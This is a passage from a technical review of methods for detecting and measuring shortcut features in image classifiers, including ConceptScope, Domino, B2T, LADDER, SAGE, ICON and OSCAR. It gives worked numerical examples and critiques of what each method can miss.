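Choi and Lim dropped units that never became strongly active and units that were active in too many images, which left 3,103, or about a tenth. GPT-4o named each remaining unit from the five images that activated it most. The names are for human readers and are not used in the sorting that follows.

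ConceptScope sorts the concepts separately for each class. Target concepts are essential for recognising the class, such as a sea turtle's shell. All others are context concepts, and those that are especially prominent in the class are bias concepts, such as the beach in pictures of sea turtles. To identify the targets, ConceptScope hides the areas where a concept appears, and then hides everything else. Each time, it measures how closely CLIP's embedding of the image matches the class name:

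- necessity = match for the full image / match with the concept hidden
- sufficiency = match with only the concept visible / match for the full image

It averages the two ratios over a sample of images from the class. In Choi and Lim's example for "freight car", the match was 0.25 for the full image, 0.20 with the train hidden, and 0.27 with only the train visible. The necessity is therefore 1.25, the sufficiency 1.08, and their mean about 1.17. The freight train counts as a target because its mean is high compared with those of the other concepts. Railway tracks and graffiti have low scores but are prominent enough in the class to count as bias concepts.

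Because these scores come from CLIP, a shortcut that CLIP uses could be mistaken for a target concept. Choi and Lim checked this by pasting albatrosses onto ocean and forest backgrounds. CLIP's match with the word "albatross" was higher over the ocean (0.281) than over the forest (0.252), so CLIP was biased towards the ocean. But in the ocean images, the alignment score (the mean of necessity and sufficiency) was 0.83 for the ocean and 1.05 for the seabird, and the ocean was correctly classed as context. This result is reassuring, but the check covers only one kind of bird.

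### Why a common concept may go unused

ConceptScope describes the data and sorts concepts without using the classifier under test, so it can find a correlation in the training data even when the test images include no exceptions that would cause errors. But a bias concept is only a candidate until someone measures its effect on the classifier.

ConceptScope's threshold for bias compares a concept with the other context concepts in the same class, not with the same concept in other classes. A common concept can therefore pass the threshold even if it doesn't help to distinguish the classes. If tree branches were equally prominent in pictures of two kinds of bird, they could pass for both, but a classifier would gain little by using them to tell the birds apart.

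Hermann and colleagues' experiments on Waterbirds showed that a concept can predict the label but have little influence on the model. ConceptScope could therefore return the same bias concept for two models that rely on it to very different degrees.

Choi and Lim compared their concepts with the behaviour of 34 ImageNet models. They divided test images into four groups by whether the target and bias concepts were strongly or weakly present. The models were most accurate when both were strong, and less accurate when only the target was. We would expect this if the models used some of the bias concepts. But images without the usual background may be harder for other reasons, and a result averaged over many concepts doesn't show which ones the models used.

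The labelled neurons raise a similar problem because they belong to a stand-in network. Wang and colleagues sorted the images in each class by how strongly they activated the spurious units, then compared 89 models on the images with the strongest and weakest activations. CLIP models lost the most accuracy when the spurious features were weak, and adversarially trained models lost the least. The network that supplied the candidates is adversarially trained, so it is of the kind that relied on them least. A feature that an ordinary model relies on heavily might not be among that network's five most important units for a class.

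### What each source can miss

| Source | What goes in | What comes out | Reported cost | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image regions (RaVL) | Validation images, class labels, the model's own encoder | Clusters of similar regions | Discovery can run on a CPU | Properties of the whole image |
| Attribute tags (HiBug2) | Validation images, class labels, a GPT model | Named combinations of tags | About 30 minutes for 10,000 images, with 50 parallel queries | Properties that the GPT model does not list |
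| Labelled neurons (Singla and Feizi; Wang and colleagues) | Training images, an adversarially trained network, human judges | Units marked as core or spurious for each class | Five workers for each of 1,160 pairs in the first study | Units outside the top five for a class |
| Sparse autoencoder (ConceptScope) | Training images, class labels, CLIP | Units sorted into target, context and bias | One GPU for training, and about $7 to name the units | Properties that CLIP barely represents |

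Regions and network units can capture a feature without a ready name, such as a particular texture. Choi and Lim tested how well their units matched properties that people had labelled, using the training data to choose the best unit for each property. The average F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls with missed cases and false alarms, was 0.83 for objects and 0.78 for backgrounds, but only 0.57 for textures and 0.55 for emotions. Automatic captions did worse on average, partly because of vague descriptions such as "irregular shapes" for a bubbly surface.

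Features that people cannot see are even harder to find. Alavi's network used a faint grating across the whole image, which a region proposal network would probably not mark because it looks for objects. Quadrants would contain the grating, and the model's own encoder might even group them by it, but someone looking at the cluster might not notice what the quadrants had in common. The other sources tend to exclude such features from the start. HiBug2 needs a property that a GPT model can describe, Singla and Feizi chose their network because people could interpret its units, and ConceptScope keeps only units that seem to represent clear concepts.

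Some features are visible but have no particular location. Singla and Feizi warn that their heatmaps may not reveal cues such as gender or race. Wang and colleagues later found a racial pattern in CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs, when they trained a final layer to recognise hair colour. Some important units responded to faces instead of hair. They saw the pattern by comparing the images that activated these units most, where the people appeared to be of one race, with the images that activated them least, where the people appeared to be of another.

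A source can also split one feature into several. The autoencoder has separate concepts for commercial airplanes, military aircraft, jets, landing planes and flying planes. HiBug, the predecessor of HiBug2, used "young", "teens" and "12" as separate tags for age. Splitting can remove a feature when a method requires a minimum number of images. If 18 images share a property and the tags split them into two groups of nine, HiBug2 would drop both groups because it requires at least 10 images.

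The opposite problem, where one cluster mixes different features, is most likely when there are few classes. With two classes, as in Waterbirds, RaVL's default range allows only 4 to 10 clusters to cover all the birds, trees, water and sky in the dataset. Varma and colleagues recommend a wider range for varied data, and they tried 20 to 50 clusters for the two-class X-ray task. Even with 794 clusters for the scene photographs, one of those they examined combined green plants with fences. Autoencoder units can also respond to several unrelated concepts, which is one reason Choi and Lim filtered them.

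HiBug2 partly addresses both problems because its list includes broad and narrow versions of the same slice. A developer can compare accuracy on white bears with accuracy on white bears sitting down. But HiBug2 can't divide a single tag. If the only background tags are "indoors" and "outdoors", forests and lakes will share a tag, and no combination of these tags will separate the land and water backgrounds in Waterbirds.

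## Measuring how much a feature contributes to errors

The most direct way to measure a feature's error effect is to compare error rates with and without it within one class, as TRoVe's error contribution score does. The class has to stay fixed even for a feature that never helps the model, because some classes are harder than others and a feature is rarely equally common in all of them. The usual task for CelebA, the celebrity photographs, is to tell blond people from everyone else. Suppose a classifier gets these invented results:

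| | Blond | Not blond | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 8 of 20 correct (40%) | 951 of 980 correct (97%) | 95.9% |
| Women | 225 of 250 correct (90%) | 728 of 750 correct (97%) | 95.3% |

Overall, the classifier is slightly more accurate on men than on women, because so few men belong to the harder class. Among blond people, its accuracy is 50 points lower on men than on women.

### Clustering images together with their errors

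The comparison requires knowing which examples have the feature. One of the early ways around this was Domino, which Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *DOMINO*, designed to look for features and errors at the same time. It embeds each validation image with CLIP, or with a similar model trained on pairs of inputs and text, and then fits a mixture model, which treats the data as a blend of overlapping slices. Each slice has a typical embedding, a distribution of correct labels and a distribution of predictions. The fit maximises:

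Σᵢ log Σⱼ P(j) × P(zᵢ | j) × P(yᵢ | j)^γ × P(ŷᵢ | j)^γ

For image i, z is the embedding, y is the correct label, and ŷ is the model's prediction. P(j) is the share of the data in slice j. The fitting procedure alternates between estimating how likely each image is to belong to each slice and updating the slices to match those estimates.

The exponent γ sets how much the labels and predictions count compared with the embedding. Eyuboglu and colleagues used 10. Suppose the model predicts "landbird" for 90% of the images in one slice and 50% in another. For an image with that prediction, the prediction term favours the first slice by 1.8 to 1 when γ is 1, and by about 357 to 1 when γ is 10. A high γ therefore tends to group images with the same kind of mistake even if they don't look very similar. Eyuboglu and colleagues advise lowering γ if the slices seem incoherent and raising it if the model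 does well on them.

Domino fits 25 slices and ranks them by how far the predictions depart from the labels:

gap(j) = Σ_c |share of slice j predicted as class c − share of slice j labelled c|

If 80% of a slice are waterbirds but the model predicts "waterbird" for only 25%, the gap is 0.55 + 0.55 = 1.10. A slice with equal numbers of two opposite mistakes would have a gap of 0 even if every prediction were wrong. Domino makes such slices unlikely by starting each one from a single cell of the confusion matrix, the table that counts each combination of label and prediction.

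To name a slice, Domino takes the slice's average embedding, subtracts the average embedding of the slice's most common class, and picks the phrase that best matches the result from a list of thousands.

For shortcuts, the mixture model may be unnecessary. In Eyuboglu and colleagues' tests on photographs, using the cells of the confusion matrix as slices worked better than the mixture model when a correlation in the training data had caused the errors. This makes sense for Waterbirds, where most of the waterbirds that a model labels "landbird" are on land. But someone still has to work out what the images in a cell have in common.

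### Keywords from misclassified images

Bias-to-Text (B2T), which Kim, Mo and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering and Mitigating Visual Biases through Keyword Explanation*, introduced, starts with the names. A captioning model describes the misclassified images of one class, and a standard algorithm extracts up to 20 keywords from the captions. B2T then uses CLIP to score each keyword a:

score(a) = average similarity of a to misclassified images − average similarity of a to correctly classified images

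Words that fit the whole class, such as "bird", score close to zero. For an ordinary Waterbirds classifier, "forest" and "woods" scored highly for waterbirds, and "ocean" and "beach" scored highly for landbirds. Captioning takes the most time, about 30 minutes for the 19,867 validation images in CelebA.

Kim and colleagues report a correlation of −0.95 between the score and what they call subgroup accuracy, across the keywords for waterbirds. Subgroup accuracy here is the chance that a random correctly classified image is more similar to the keyword than a random misclassified one, not the percentage of correct predictions. Both measures compare the same similarities between the same two sets of images, so a strong correlation is almost guaranteed and is only weak evidence that high-scoring keywords mark high error rates.

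Kim and colleagues also list the score and the ordinary accuracy for 20 candidate keywords per class. Across these keywords, the correlation between the two is about −0.57 for landbirds and only −0.06 for waterbirds. The waterbird correlation is so weak largely because of two keywords with 0% accuracy, and without them it is about −0.40. The score does have some relationship to accuracy, but a much weaker one than the −0.95 correlation suggests.

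The score also doesn't depend on how many mistakes the model makes. Suppose half of 100 waterbirds are in a forest. One model misclassifies 20 of the forest birds and 5 of the others. A better model misclassifies 4 and 1. If similarity to "forest" simply reflected whether an image shows one, the results would be:

| | Worse model | Better model |
|---|---|---|
| Forest images among the mistakes | 80% | 80% |
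| Forest images among the correct predictions | 40% | 48% |
| Difference, as in B2T's score | 40 points | 32 points |
| Difference in error rate | 30 points | 6 points |

The error effect falls by four-fifths, but the B2T score falls by only about a fifth. Something similar happened when Kim and colleagues compared an ordinary classifier with one trained to do well on its worst group. The score for "forest" fell only from 2.27 to 1.97, although in their results this kind of training raises worst-group accuracy from 62.6% to 89.9%. So the score can help name the errors, but judging how serious they are still requires the error rate.

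The captioning model can also rely on shortcuts. One of the highest-scoring keywords for misclassified landbirds was "seagull", probably because the captioning model also used the water to identify the bird. In this case the keyword still correctly indicated a water background. On chest X-rays, the model produced phrases such as "broken nose", and Kim and colleagues conclude that medical images need a specialised captioning model.

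### When the errors come from something missing

B2T's keywords usually name the opposite of the shortcut. For example, when the model associates waterbirds with water, the keyword is "forest". This works because the images without water have something in common, but in other cases the images that lack the shortcut may share nothing that a caption would mention.

For example, doctors treat a collapsed lung (pneumothorax) with a chest tube, so a model can learn to recognise the tube instead of the condition. *LADDER* (Ghosh, Syed and colleagues, 2024) reports that a classifier's accuracy on patients with pneumothorax was about 98% when a tube was present and 31% when it was not. The untreated patients most need a diagnosis, and only the absence of a tube distinguishes them as a group.

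LADDER defines an error slice as the images of a class that lack some attribute. It first learns to map the classifier's internal representations into the space of a vision-language model such as CLIP. It then subtracts the average mapped representation of misclassified images from that of correctly classified ones, and finds the captions or radiology reports closest to the difference. This is almost B2T's formula with the sign reversed, so it finds descriptions of what helps the classifier.

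GPT-4o then reads the top 100 or 200 sentences, without seeing any images, and proposes attributes that the classifier may depend on. It also writes several test sentences for each attribute. LADDER treats an image as lacking the attribute if its similarity to these sentences is below a threshold, and counts those images as an error slice if their error rate exceeds the rate for the whole class by at least 10%.

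Comparing a slice with the whole class is less sensitive than comparing it with the rest of the class. In the pneumothorax example, the error rate is about 2% with a tube and 69% without one, a difference of 67 points. If 90% of the patients had no tube, the error rate for the whole class would be about 62%, and the slice would exceed it by only 7 points. If the 10% threshold means percentage points, LADDER would miss the slice. This shortcut would therefore be harder to detect in a validation set with a larger share of untreated patients.

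Attributes can come from metadata as well as captions. Ghosh and colleagues gave GPT-4o the metadata of a set of mammograms, and it suggested the patient's age. The classifier's accuracy differed by 19.5 points between patients over 70 and the rest. Age may affect how hard a mammogram is to read, so the gap alone doesn't show that the classifier uses age as a shortcut.

### Attributing the loss to features

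All of these scores count predictions as right or wrong. A loss function also measures how wrong they are, so it can reveal a feature that makes the model less confident in the correct answer without changing the prediction. *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) proposes SAGE, which divides the loss among the model's input features.

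SAGE first defines the value of a set of features S as the reduction in average loss when the model knows only those features, compared with knowing none:

v(S) = average loss with no features − average loss with the features in S

A feature's SAGE value is its average effect on v when SAGE adds it to every possible set of the other features:

φᵢ = (1/d) × Σ_S [v(S with i) − v(S)] / C(d − 1, |S|)

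Here d is the number of features, and the sum covers every set S that leaves out feature i. C(d − 1, |S|) is the number of such sets of the same size as S, so each size gets equal weight. A feature's value is positive if it lowers the loss and negative if it raises the loss. The values for all features add up to the total reduction in loss.

Averaging over sets of features matters when features overlap. If two features carry the same information, removing either one alone does not increase the error. A method that removes one feature at a time would therefore treat both as unimportant, while SAGE gives them equal credit.

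To see how a SAGE value differs from a measure of reliance, take a model with two inputs, the bird and the background. Its output is the probability of "waterbird". It starts at 0.5, then the bird moves it up or down by 0.2 and the background by 0.3. The bird always indicates the correct class. In a balanced validation set, the background agrees with the bird half the time. In a skewed set, it agrees 95% of the time. With squared error as the loss, and equal numbers of each kind of bird and background, the results are:

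| | Balanced set | Skewed set |
|---|---|---|
| Loss with neither feature | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Loss with the bird only | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Loss with the background only | 0.34 | 0.07 |
| Loss with both | 0.18 | 0.018 |
| SAGE value of the bird | 0.160 | 0.106 |
| SAGE value of the background | −0.090 | 0.126 |

For the background in the balanced set, the contribution is ½ × [(0.25 − 0.34) + (0.09 − 0.18)] = −0.09. The background moves the output by 0.3 in every image of both sets, so the model relies on it equally in both. But it raises the loss in the balanced set and lowers it in the skewed set, where the shortcut looks more useful than the bird.

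A simpler version of this split measures, for each image, how much a feature changes the prediction and how much it changes the error. For a waterbird on water, the background raises the output from 0.7 to 1.0, which lowers the absolute error by 0.3. For a waterbird on land, it lowers the output from 0.7 to 0.4, which raises the error by 0.3. In the balanced set, these changes in error average to zero, even though the background reduces accuracy from 100% to 50%. Because averages can hide a shortcut this way, it's worth calculating the contributions separately for each group if labels are available, or at least checking how widely they vary.

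Covert and colleagues tested whether SAGE could reveal a faulty input. In a dataset of bank marketing calls, they shifted the month by one in the test data or changed the unit of call length. The model's accuracy fell, and the altered feature's SAGE value fell well below its value on clean data. Nobody had to suspect that feature in advance, but the dataset already had a separate column for it. An image classifier's input is pixels, with no "background" column, so someone must first find a way to withhold the background.

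A feature's SAGE value also depends on how SAGE fills in the features it withholds. The original definition uses values that are plausible given the known features. A feature the model doesn't use can then get a non-zero value because it provides information about one the model does use. In practice, Covert and colleagues draw the missing values from the whole dataset, as in the table above. This reflects the model's own workings more closely, but can create combinations of values that never occur in real data.

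### Whether the top candidates name a shortcut

A high score is useful only if it leads to a feature that someone can act on. In *Clarify*, Lee, Lam and colleagues (2024) checked this for B2T on several ImageNet classes. They had already found shortcuts in these classes by comparing correct and incorrect predictions and briefly describing the difference, such as "rocky hillside" for bighorn sheep.

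B2T found relevant keywords, but the highest-scoring ones often described something close to the class, such as "goat" for bighorn. Lee and colleagues also used each description to split the images of a class in two. Average accuracy on the harder part was 21.1% for their own human descriptions and 45.2% for B2T's keywords, so the keywords were worse at isolating the failures. Retraining with their descriptions raised accuracy on the harder parts to 28.7%, while retraining with B2T's keywords lowered it slightly to 44.3%.

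The comparison favours the human descriptions, because Lee and colleagues wrote them themselves and chose classes where they had already succeeded. But the same problem appears in Kim and colleagues' own results. Their top keyword for images of horizontal bars was "swings", and the model often misclassifies these images as "swing". For ants, one of the top keywords was "bee". Such a keyword may only repeat the model's mistake, or it may reveal a wrong label. For example, Kim and colleagues found bees that ImageNet had labelled as flies.

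People can also give poor descriptions. In Lee and colleagues' study of 26 non-experts, some answers were too general or described the class itself, and some participants noticed only very obvious features, such as a large object.

### Few images and many candidates

Two of the waterbird keywords in Kim and colleagues' list, "area" and "great bird", have an accuracy of 0%, so a ranking by error rate would put them first. But B2T takes its keywords from captions of misclassified images, so a word that appears in only one caption can have an accuracy of 0% because of that one image. Kim and colleagues don't report how many images each keyword covers. Both words have a B2T score below zero, so the score helps to filter them out in this case.

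A confidence interval shows how little a high error rate may mean. These three candidates are invented:

| Candidate | Misclassified | Error rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 of 1 | 100% | 21% to 100% |
| B | 6 of 10 | 60% | 31% to 83% |
| C | 80 of 200 | 40% | 33% to 47% |

Sorting by error rate gives the order A, B, C. If the model had classified two more of B's images correctly, B would have tied with C. Sorting by the lower end of the interval reverses the order to C, B, A, which puts the best-supported candidate first. Estimating an error rate of around 40% to within 10 percentage points takes about 92 images with the feature, all from the same class.

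Testing many candidates makes the problem worse. Suppose the true error rate for a class is 20%, and we test 500 irrelevant features that each appear in 10 images. The chance of six or more mistakes among 10 images is about 0.6%, so about three of the 500 features would look at least as bad as B by luck. C's result would be almost impossible by luck, because 80 mistakes is seven standard deviations above the expected 40.

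One remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual 5% significance threshold by the number of tests, giving 0.01% for 500 candidates. At that threshold, B would fail and C would pass. The correction is stricter than necessary when candidates overlap, as HiBug2's slices do.

A permutation test handles the overlap better. The developer shuffles the model's predictions among the images within each class, reruns the whole search and records the highest score. Repeating this many times shows how high the highest score tends to be when no feature is related to the errors. For Domino, each rerun has to refit the slices, because they depend on the predictions.

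### Features that accompany hard examples

Even when there are enough images to make chance an unlikely explanation, the feature may cause errors without being a shortcut, as blur does. Kim and colleagues ran B2T on ImageNet photographs with artificial snow added. One of the top keywords was "rain falling", and accuracy on the matching images was 0.9%, compared with 64.6% overall. The snow probably just covered the objects, but Kim and colleagues count this as a bias too.

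If the task has few classes, the most useful check is to measure the same feature's effect in the other classes. A shortcut such as the forest background in Waterbirds has opposite effects on accuracy in the two classes, while heavy snow is more likely to lower accuracy in both. If the task has many classes, repeatedly predicting the same wrong class, such as "bee" for ants on flowers, is a better sign of a shortcut than wrong predictions that vary from image to image.

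Another check is to test a second model that doesn't have the suspected shortcut. When Kim and colleagues trained a CelebA classifier to do well on its worst group, "man" no longer appeared among the keywords for misclassified blond people. If photographs of blond men had been unusually hard to classify, the second model should have often misclassified them too. A developer can also compare images that are similar in sharpness, object size and lighting but differ in the candidate feature, although this leaves fewer images for each comparison.

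### Slices that leave out the successes

A coherent slice with many errors can lead to the wrong conclusion if it contains only some of the images that share the feature. Suppose a model misclassifies 60 of 300 waterbirds, but only 10 of the 100 that are standing on rocks. Domino groups images partly by the model's predictions, so it might produce a slice with nine of these 10 mistakes and only three of the correct predictions. All 12 images would show a bird on rocks, and the error rate would be 75%. Someone looking at the slice could conclude that rocks cause errors, even though the model misclassifies only 10% of all waterbirds on rocks, compared with 20% of waterbirds overall.

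In Kim and colleagues' results for CelebA, the keywords "clothing" and "outfit" came from captions of misclassified blond people. Yet accuracy on the blond people who matched these words was 93.5%, compared with 86.0% for the whole class. Accuracy for "man" was 38.2%, so that keyword did describe a real weakness.

The solution is to treat the name of a slice as a hypothesis and test it on every image it applies to. For a slice named "waterbirds on rocks", this means finding all such images, without looking at whether the model classified them correctly, and recalculating the error rate. Lee and colleagues built this test into their tool, which divides the validation images by their similarity to a description the user enters and shows how well the description separates mistakes from correct predictions. CLIP will put some images on the wrong side of the threshold, so it is worth checking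 a sample from both sides by hand for candidates near the top of the list.

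## Measuring how much the model relies on a feature

A feature such as blur can raise the error rate without the model relying on it. To measure reliance, we need to keep three questions apart:

- Readability: can we recover the feature from the model's internal representation?
- Association: does the model's output vary with the feature across the validation examples?
- Dependence: would the output change if we removed the feature and left everything else as it was?

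Reliance means dependence. Readability and association are easier to measure, so they often stand in for it.

A classifier's predictions can be strongly associated with a feature it doesn't use. Suppose a Waterbirds validation set has equal numbers of waterbirds and landbirds, with 95% of each on their usual background. A classifier that uses only the bird and is always right predicts "waterbird" for 95% of the water images and 5% of the land images, a difference of 90 percentage points. For a classifier that uses only the background, the difference is 100 points. The associations are almost equal, although only the second classifier relies on the background.

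Comparing images within a class solves this case, because the first classifier gives the same output for all waterbirds. It doesn't help when two properties often occur together within a class. If boats often appear with water, the output of a model that uses the water will also vary with the boats. TRoVe's static bias score has a similar weakness, because a frozen clip of the water would also show the boats.

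### Why scoring one feature at a time gives false positives

The most common test of readability is a linear probe, a simple classifier or regression that predicts a feature from the activations of one layer. Developers usually fit a separate probe for each feature. *ICON decomposition* (Rane, Simnacher and colleagues, 2026) argues that fitting probes separately gives high scores to features the model doesn't use.

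Suppose a model's output depends only on water, and water and boats have a correlation of 0.6. Boats alone then explain 0.6² = 36% of the variance in the output. In a regression that already includes water, boats explain no additional variance.

ICON applies the same idea to a whole layer. It needs validation examples labelled with the correct class and every candidate feature (Rane and colleagues call these features concepts). ICON uses partial least squares to find a weighted combination of concepts and a weighted combination of the layer's units that vary together as strongly as possible. It then subtracts this pair from the data and looks for another, stopping when a new pair would add less than 1% of the total covariation.

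Within each pair, ICON adds the concepts to a regression one at a time, starting with the one that has the largest weight. Each concept gets credit only for the variance it adds to what the earlier ones explain:

importance(k) = Σᵢ ‖γᵢ‖² × ΔSSᵢₖ / Var(H)

H is the layer's activations, and ΔSSᵢₖ is the variance that concept k adds in pair i. The vector γᵢ describes how strongly each unit varies with that pair, so multiplying ΔSSᵢₖ by the squared length of γᵢ converts it into variance in the whole layer.

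The method divides a total importance of 1 among the concepts, the correct class label (the outcome), and an unexplained remainder. The outcome stands in for relevant evidence that nobody has labelled, such as the shape of a bird's bill. A large remainder may mean that the list of concepts lacks an important one, or that the layer represents a listed concept in a way that a linear method cannot capture.

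Rane and colleagues first tested ICON on artificial images of coloured shapes, where they controlled which concepts affected the images. Only 15 of the 100 concepts did, so the other 85 had a true importance of zero. They trained 90 networks and measured each method's error on a scale from 0 (perfect agreement with the true importances) to 1. In the two hidden layers before the output, ICON's errors were 0.34 and 0.22, compared with 0.52 and 0.39 for the best of seven other methods. When an irrelevant concept's correlation with a relevant one rose from 0 to 0.6, its score from a linear probe increased at least eightfold, while its ICON score increased by no more than a fifth.

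They then inserted a microscope lens into some of the melanoma images in a skin-cancer dataset. Ten models trained with the lens in 0% to 90% of these images came to rely on it to different degrees. ICON's score for the lens at the output, as a share of the total for all concepts and classes, rose from about 0 to 43%.

The model trained without the lens could not have learned to use it as a shortcut. ICON gave the lens less than 1% in that model's last two layers, even when the lens and melanoma had a correlation of 0.94 in the validation images. The linear probe gave it up to 12%. The early layers represented the lens, because it was in the images, but the later layers filtered it out.

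The test on real data used brain scans and 30 concepts that often correlate with one another. For a network that predicts a person's age, the linear probe ranked employment status highest after age, presumably because older people are more likely to be retired, but ICON gave it almost no importance. Rane and colleagues then used a conditional independence test on eight concepts to check whether the prediction still varies with each one after accounting for age and the other seven. It did for only three concepts, which were the three that ICON ranked highest after age, and it did not for employment status.

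Another network identified binge drinkers with 60.0% accuracy, where chance is 50%. ICON attributed the network's output mainly to sex. When Rane and colleagues retrained the network on a subsample in which sex no longer correlated with drinking, accuracy fell to 53.3%. This supports ICON's result, although the smaller training set may also have lowered accuracy.

### What ICON does with shared variance

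When two concepts are correlated, no calculation on the same data can determine which one accounts for the variance they share. ICON assigns that variance to the concept with the larger weight, which reduces false positives but can cause it to miss a shortcut.

For example, suppose a Waterbirds model's output is a weighted sum of the bird and the background, each coded as +1 for water and −1 for land. The bird always matches the class label. Applying ICON to the output gives these shares:

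| Model's output | Validation set | Class label | Background |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 × bird + 0.5 × background | Balanced | 59% | 41% |
| 0.6 × bird + 0.5 × background | 95% on the usual background | 96% | 4% |
| 0.5 × bird + 0.6 × background | Balanced | 41% | 59% |
| 0.5 × bird + 0.6 × background | 95% on the usual background | 4% | 96% |

The balanced set shows that the two models rely on the background to a similar degree. In the skewed set, where bird and background have a correlation of 0.9, the background's share is either 4% or 96%. A low ICON score is therefore weak evidence when the concept closely follows the label. Rane and colleagues tested whether the score rises with reliance on the lens, but they used validation images with a correlation of only about 0.3.

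ICON also can't find a concept that nobody has labelled, but it doesn't need much labelled data. On the artificial images, its error levelled off at about 250 labelled examples.

### Comparing the regions that three models use

OSCAR needs labels for only one suspected feature but requires two extra models. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method, which was designed for sensitive attributes such as sex. These can be hard to see in a medical image even when a network can detect them.

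OSCAR compares the tested model with a baseline and an attribute model. The baseline learns the same task from data in which the attribute doesn't predict the label, or does so as little as possible. The attribute model learns to predict the attribute. For each model and test image, OSCAR makes an attribution map, a heatmap that estimates how much each part of the image contributed to the prediction. It divides the maps into the same set of regions, ranks the regions within each image, and takes each region's median rank across images. Each model's median ranks form its profile R.

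A high correlation between the profiles of the tested model and the attribute model might only mean that both use the middle of the image. OSCAR therefore also calculates what each profile has left after a regression on the baseline's profile. With e for these residuals, its three scores are:

- pairwise correlation = corr(R_tested, R_attribute)
- partial correlation = corr(e_tested, e_attribute)
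- deviation-based correlation = corr(e_tested, R_attribute)

Suppose the tested model's profile has a correlation of 0.5 with the attribute model's and 0.8 with the baseline's, and the attribute model and baseline have a correlation of 0.6. The partial correlation is:

(0.5 − 0.8 × 0.6) / √((1 − 0.8²) × (1 − 0.6²)) = 0.04

The baseline accounts for almost all of the apparent similarity. If the tested model's correlation with the baseline were only 0.3, the partial correlation would be 0.42.

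Achara and colleagues trained hair-colour classifiers on 10,000 CelebA photographs that included only 25 blond men and 25 women who were not blond. The partial correlation with a gender model was about 0.96 for the ResNet-50 classifier and 0.85 for the InceptionV3 classifier. As they increased each rare group to 2,000 images, the partial correlation fell below zero. In a similar test on chest X-rays, with fluid around the lungs as the label and sex as the attribute, the partial correlation fell towards zero. The pairwise correlation on the X-rays hardly changed, so it would not have shown the difference.

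These models also show that a feature may be readable from a model's hidden layer but have little influence on its predictions. Achara and colleagues trained a linear probe to predict gender from the ResNet-50's last hidden layer and measured its AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. The AUC was 0.982 for the most biased hair-colour model and 0.972 for the balanced one, although the balanced model was much more accurate on its worst group. For InceptionV3 on X-rays, the AUC fell further, from 0.877 to 0.758, but the probe could still predict sex from the balanced model better than by guessing.

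Removing the direction that the probe had found barely changed the predictions, even in the biased models. These models may still have used the attribute, because the same information may be available from many other directions. *An XAI-based Analysis of Shortcut Learning in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that networks only partly separate spurious features from others, and that the degree of separation varies with the architecture. Removing one direction can therefore leave part of a feature in place, or remove some relevant information as well.

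OSCAR doesn't require searching for a direction, but matching regions don't prove that two models use the same feature. Hair can indicate both hair colour and gender, so two models could rank it highly for different reasons. The scores also depend on the quality of the attribution maps and on how well the images line up. Faces and registered brain scans line up better than wildlife photographs, where a bird or a patch of water may be anywhere. OSCAR's significance test shuffles the regions, which may exaggerate the evidence because neighbouring regions tend to have similar ranks.

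### Following the gradient from a mistake

Gradients measure how small changes to a model's activations would change its output or loss. *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues, 2026) uses gradients to rank candidate features without any feature labels.

Their method first collects the images that the model assigns to a class, cuts out patches, and records the activations for each patch in a matrix A. Non-negative matrix factorisation then approximates this matrix as a product:

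A ≈ U × Wᵀ

Each column of W is a concept direction, and U contains the amount of each concept in each patch. No number in either matrix can be negative, so concepts can only add to the activations. The method uses the same directions to find which concepts are active in each whole image. Vitry and colleagues used ten concepts per class for Waterbirds.

The next step uses the model's mistakes. For an image with activations a, the method takes one step of size d that lowers the loss L for the correct label:

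a′ = a − d × ∇L(a)

It then compares the active concepts before and after the step. For class y, a false negative is an image of y that the model assigns to another class, and a false positive is an image of another class that the model assigns to y. The score for concept k is:

- E_FN = share of false negatives with k active after the step − share before
- E_FP = share of false positives with k active before the step − share after
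- S = ½ × (E_FN + E_FP)

The idea is that a missed waterbird still looks like a waterbird, so the evidence that would correct the prediction is probably the missing water. For a landbird that the model calls a waterbird, the evidence to remove is probably the water behind it. In this invented example, the model misses 40 waterbirds and labels 20 landbirds "waterbird":

| Concept | Active in missed waterbirds, before → after | Active in mislabelled landbirds, before → after | E_FN | E_FP | S |
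|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sea | 4 → 32 of 40 | 18 → 5 of 20 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| Webbed feet | 34 → 36 of 40 | 6 → 4 of 20 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.08 |

Vitry and colleagues treat a score above 0.55 as a sign of a shortcut. On Waterbirds, the patches that most activated concepts above that threshold were on average more than 80% background. This agreement between score and background may be partly due to the threshold, which they chose using results from Waterbirds and a dataset of coloured digits.

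The result on CelebA was less clear. The high-scoring concepts had an average correlation of 0.16 with the gender labels, compared with 0.12 for the other concepts. Patches for one of the high-scoring concepts seemed to show the shape and length of the hair. Hair length may be a shortcut for hair colour, partly because it differs between men and women, but a search for a "gender" concept would have missed it. Recognising gender also depends on the whole face, and each small patch shows only part of it.

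The reasoning behind the score has another gap. Vitry and colleagues take the activations from the last layer before the classifier's output stage. If that stage is linear and there are two classes, the gradient is:

∇L = −(1 − p) × (w_correct − w_other)

Here p is the probability of the correct class, and the two w's are the output weights for the classes. The gradient has the same direction for every missed waterbird and varies only in length, so it contains no information about why the model missed a particular bird. The score separates the sea from webbed feet only because the webbed-feet concept is usually active already. If plants hid the feet in most of the missed waterbirds, the step could activate that concept too, and a relevant feature would get a high score.

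The method also needs enough mistakes to average over. Like TRoVe, it could miss a shortcut that always agrees with the label in the validation set.

### Checking the predictions by ablation

Researchers can test whether a model depends on part of a representation by setting a unit to zero and running the rest of the model, a method called ablation. Two studies of language models compare the effects of ablation with the results of probes and gradients. Both test whether a unit influences the output when a feature can be read from it or is associated with it. Neither study looks for shortcuts in image classifiers.

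Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, examined sparse autoencoder units in GPT-2, two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1. The tasks included naming capitals and simple arithmetic. For each ablation, they made two predictions of the change in the log-probability of the correct answer:

- gradient prediction = change in the activations × gradient of the output
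- probe prediction = average change in the unit's activation × slope of the output on that activation across prompts

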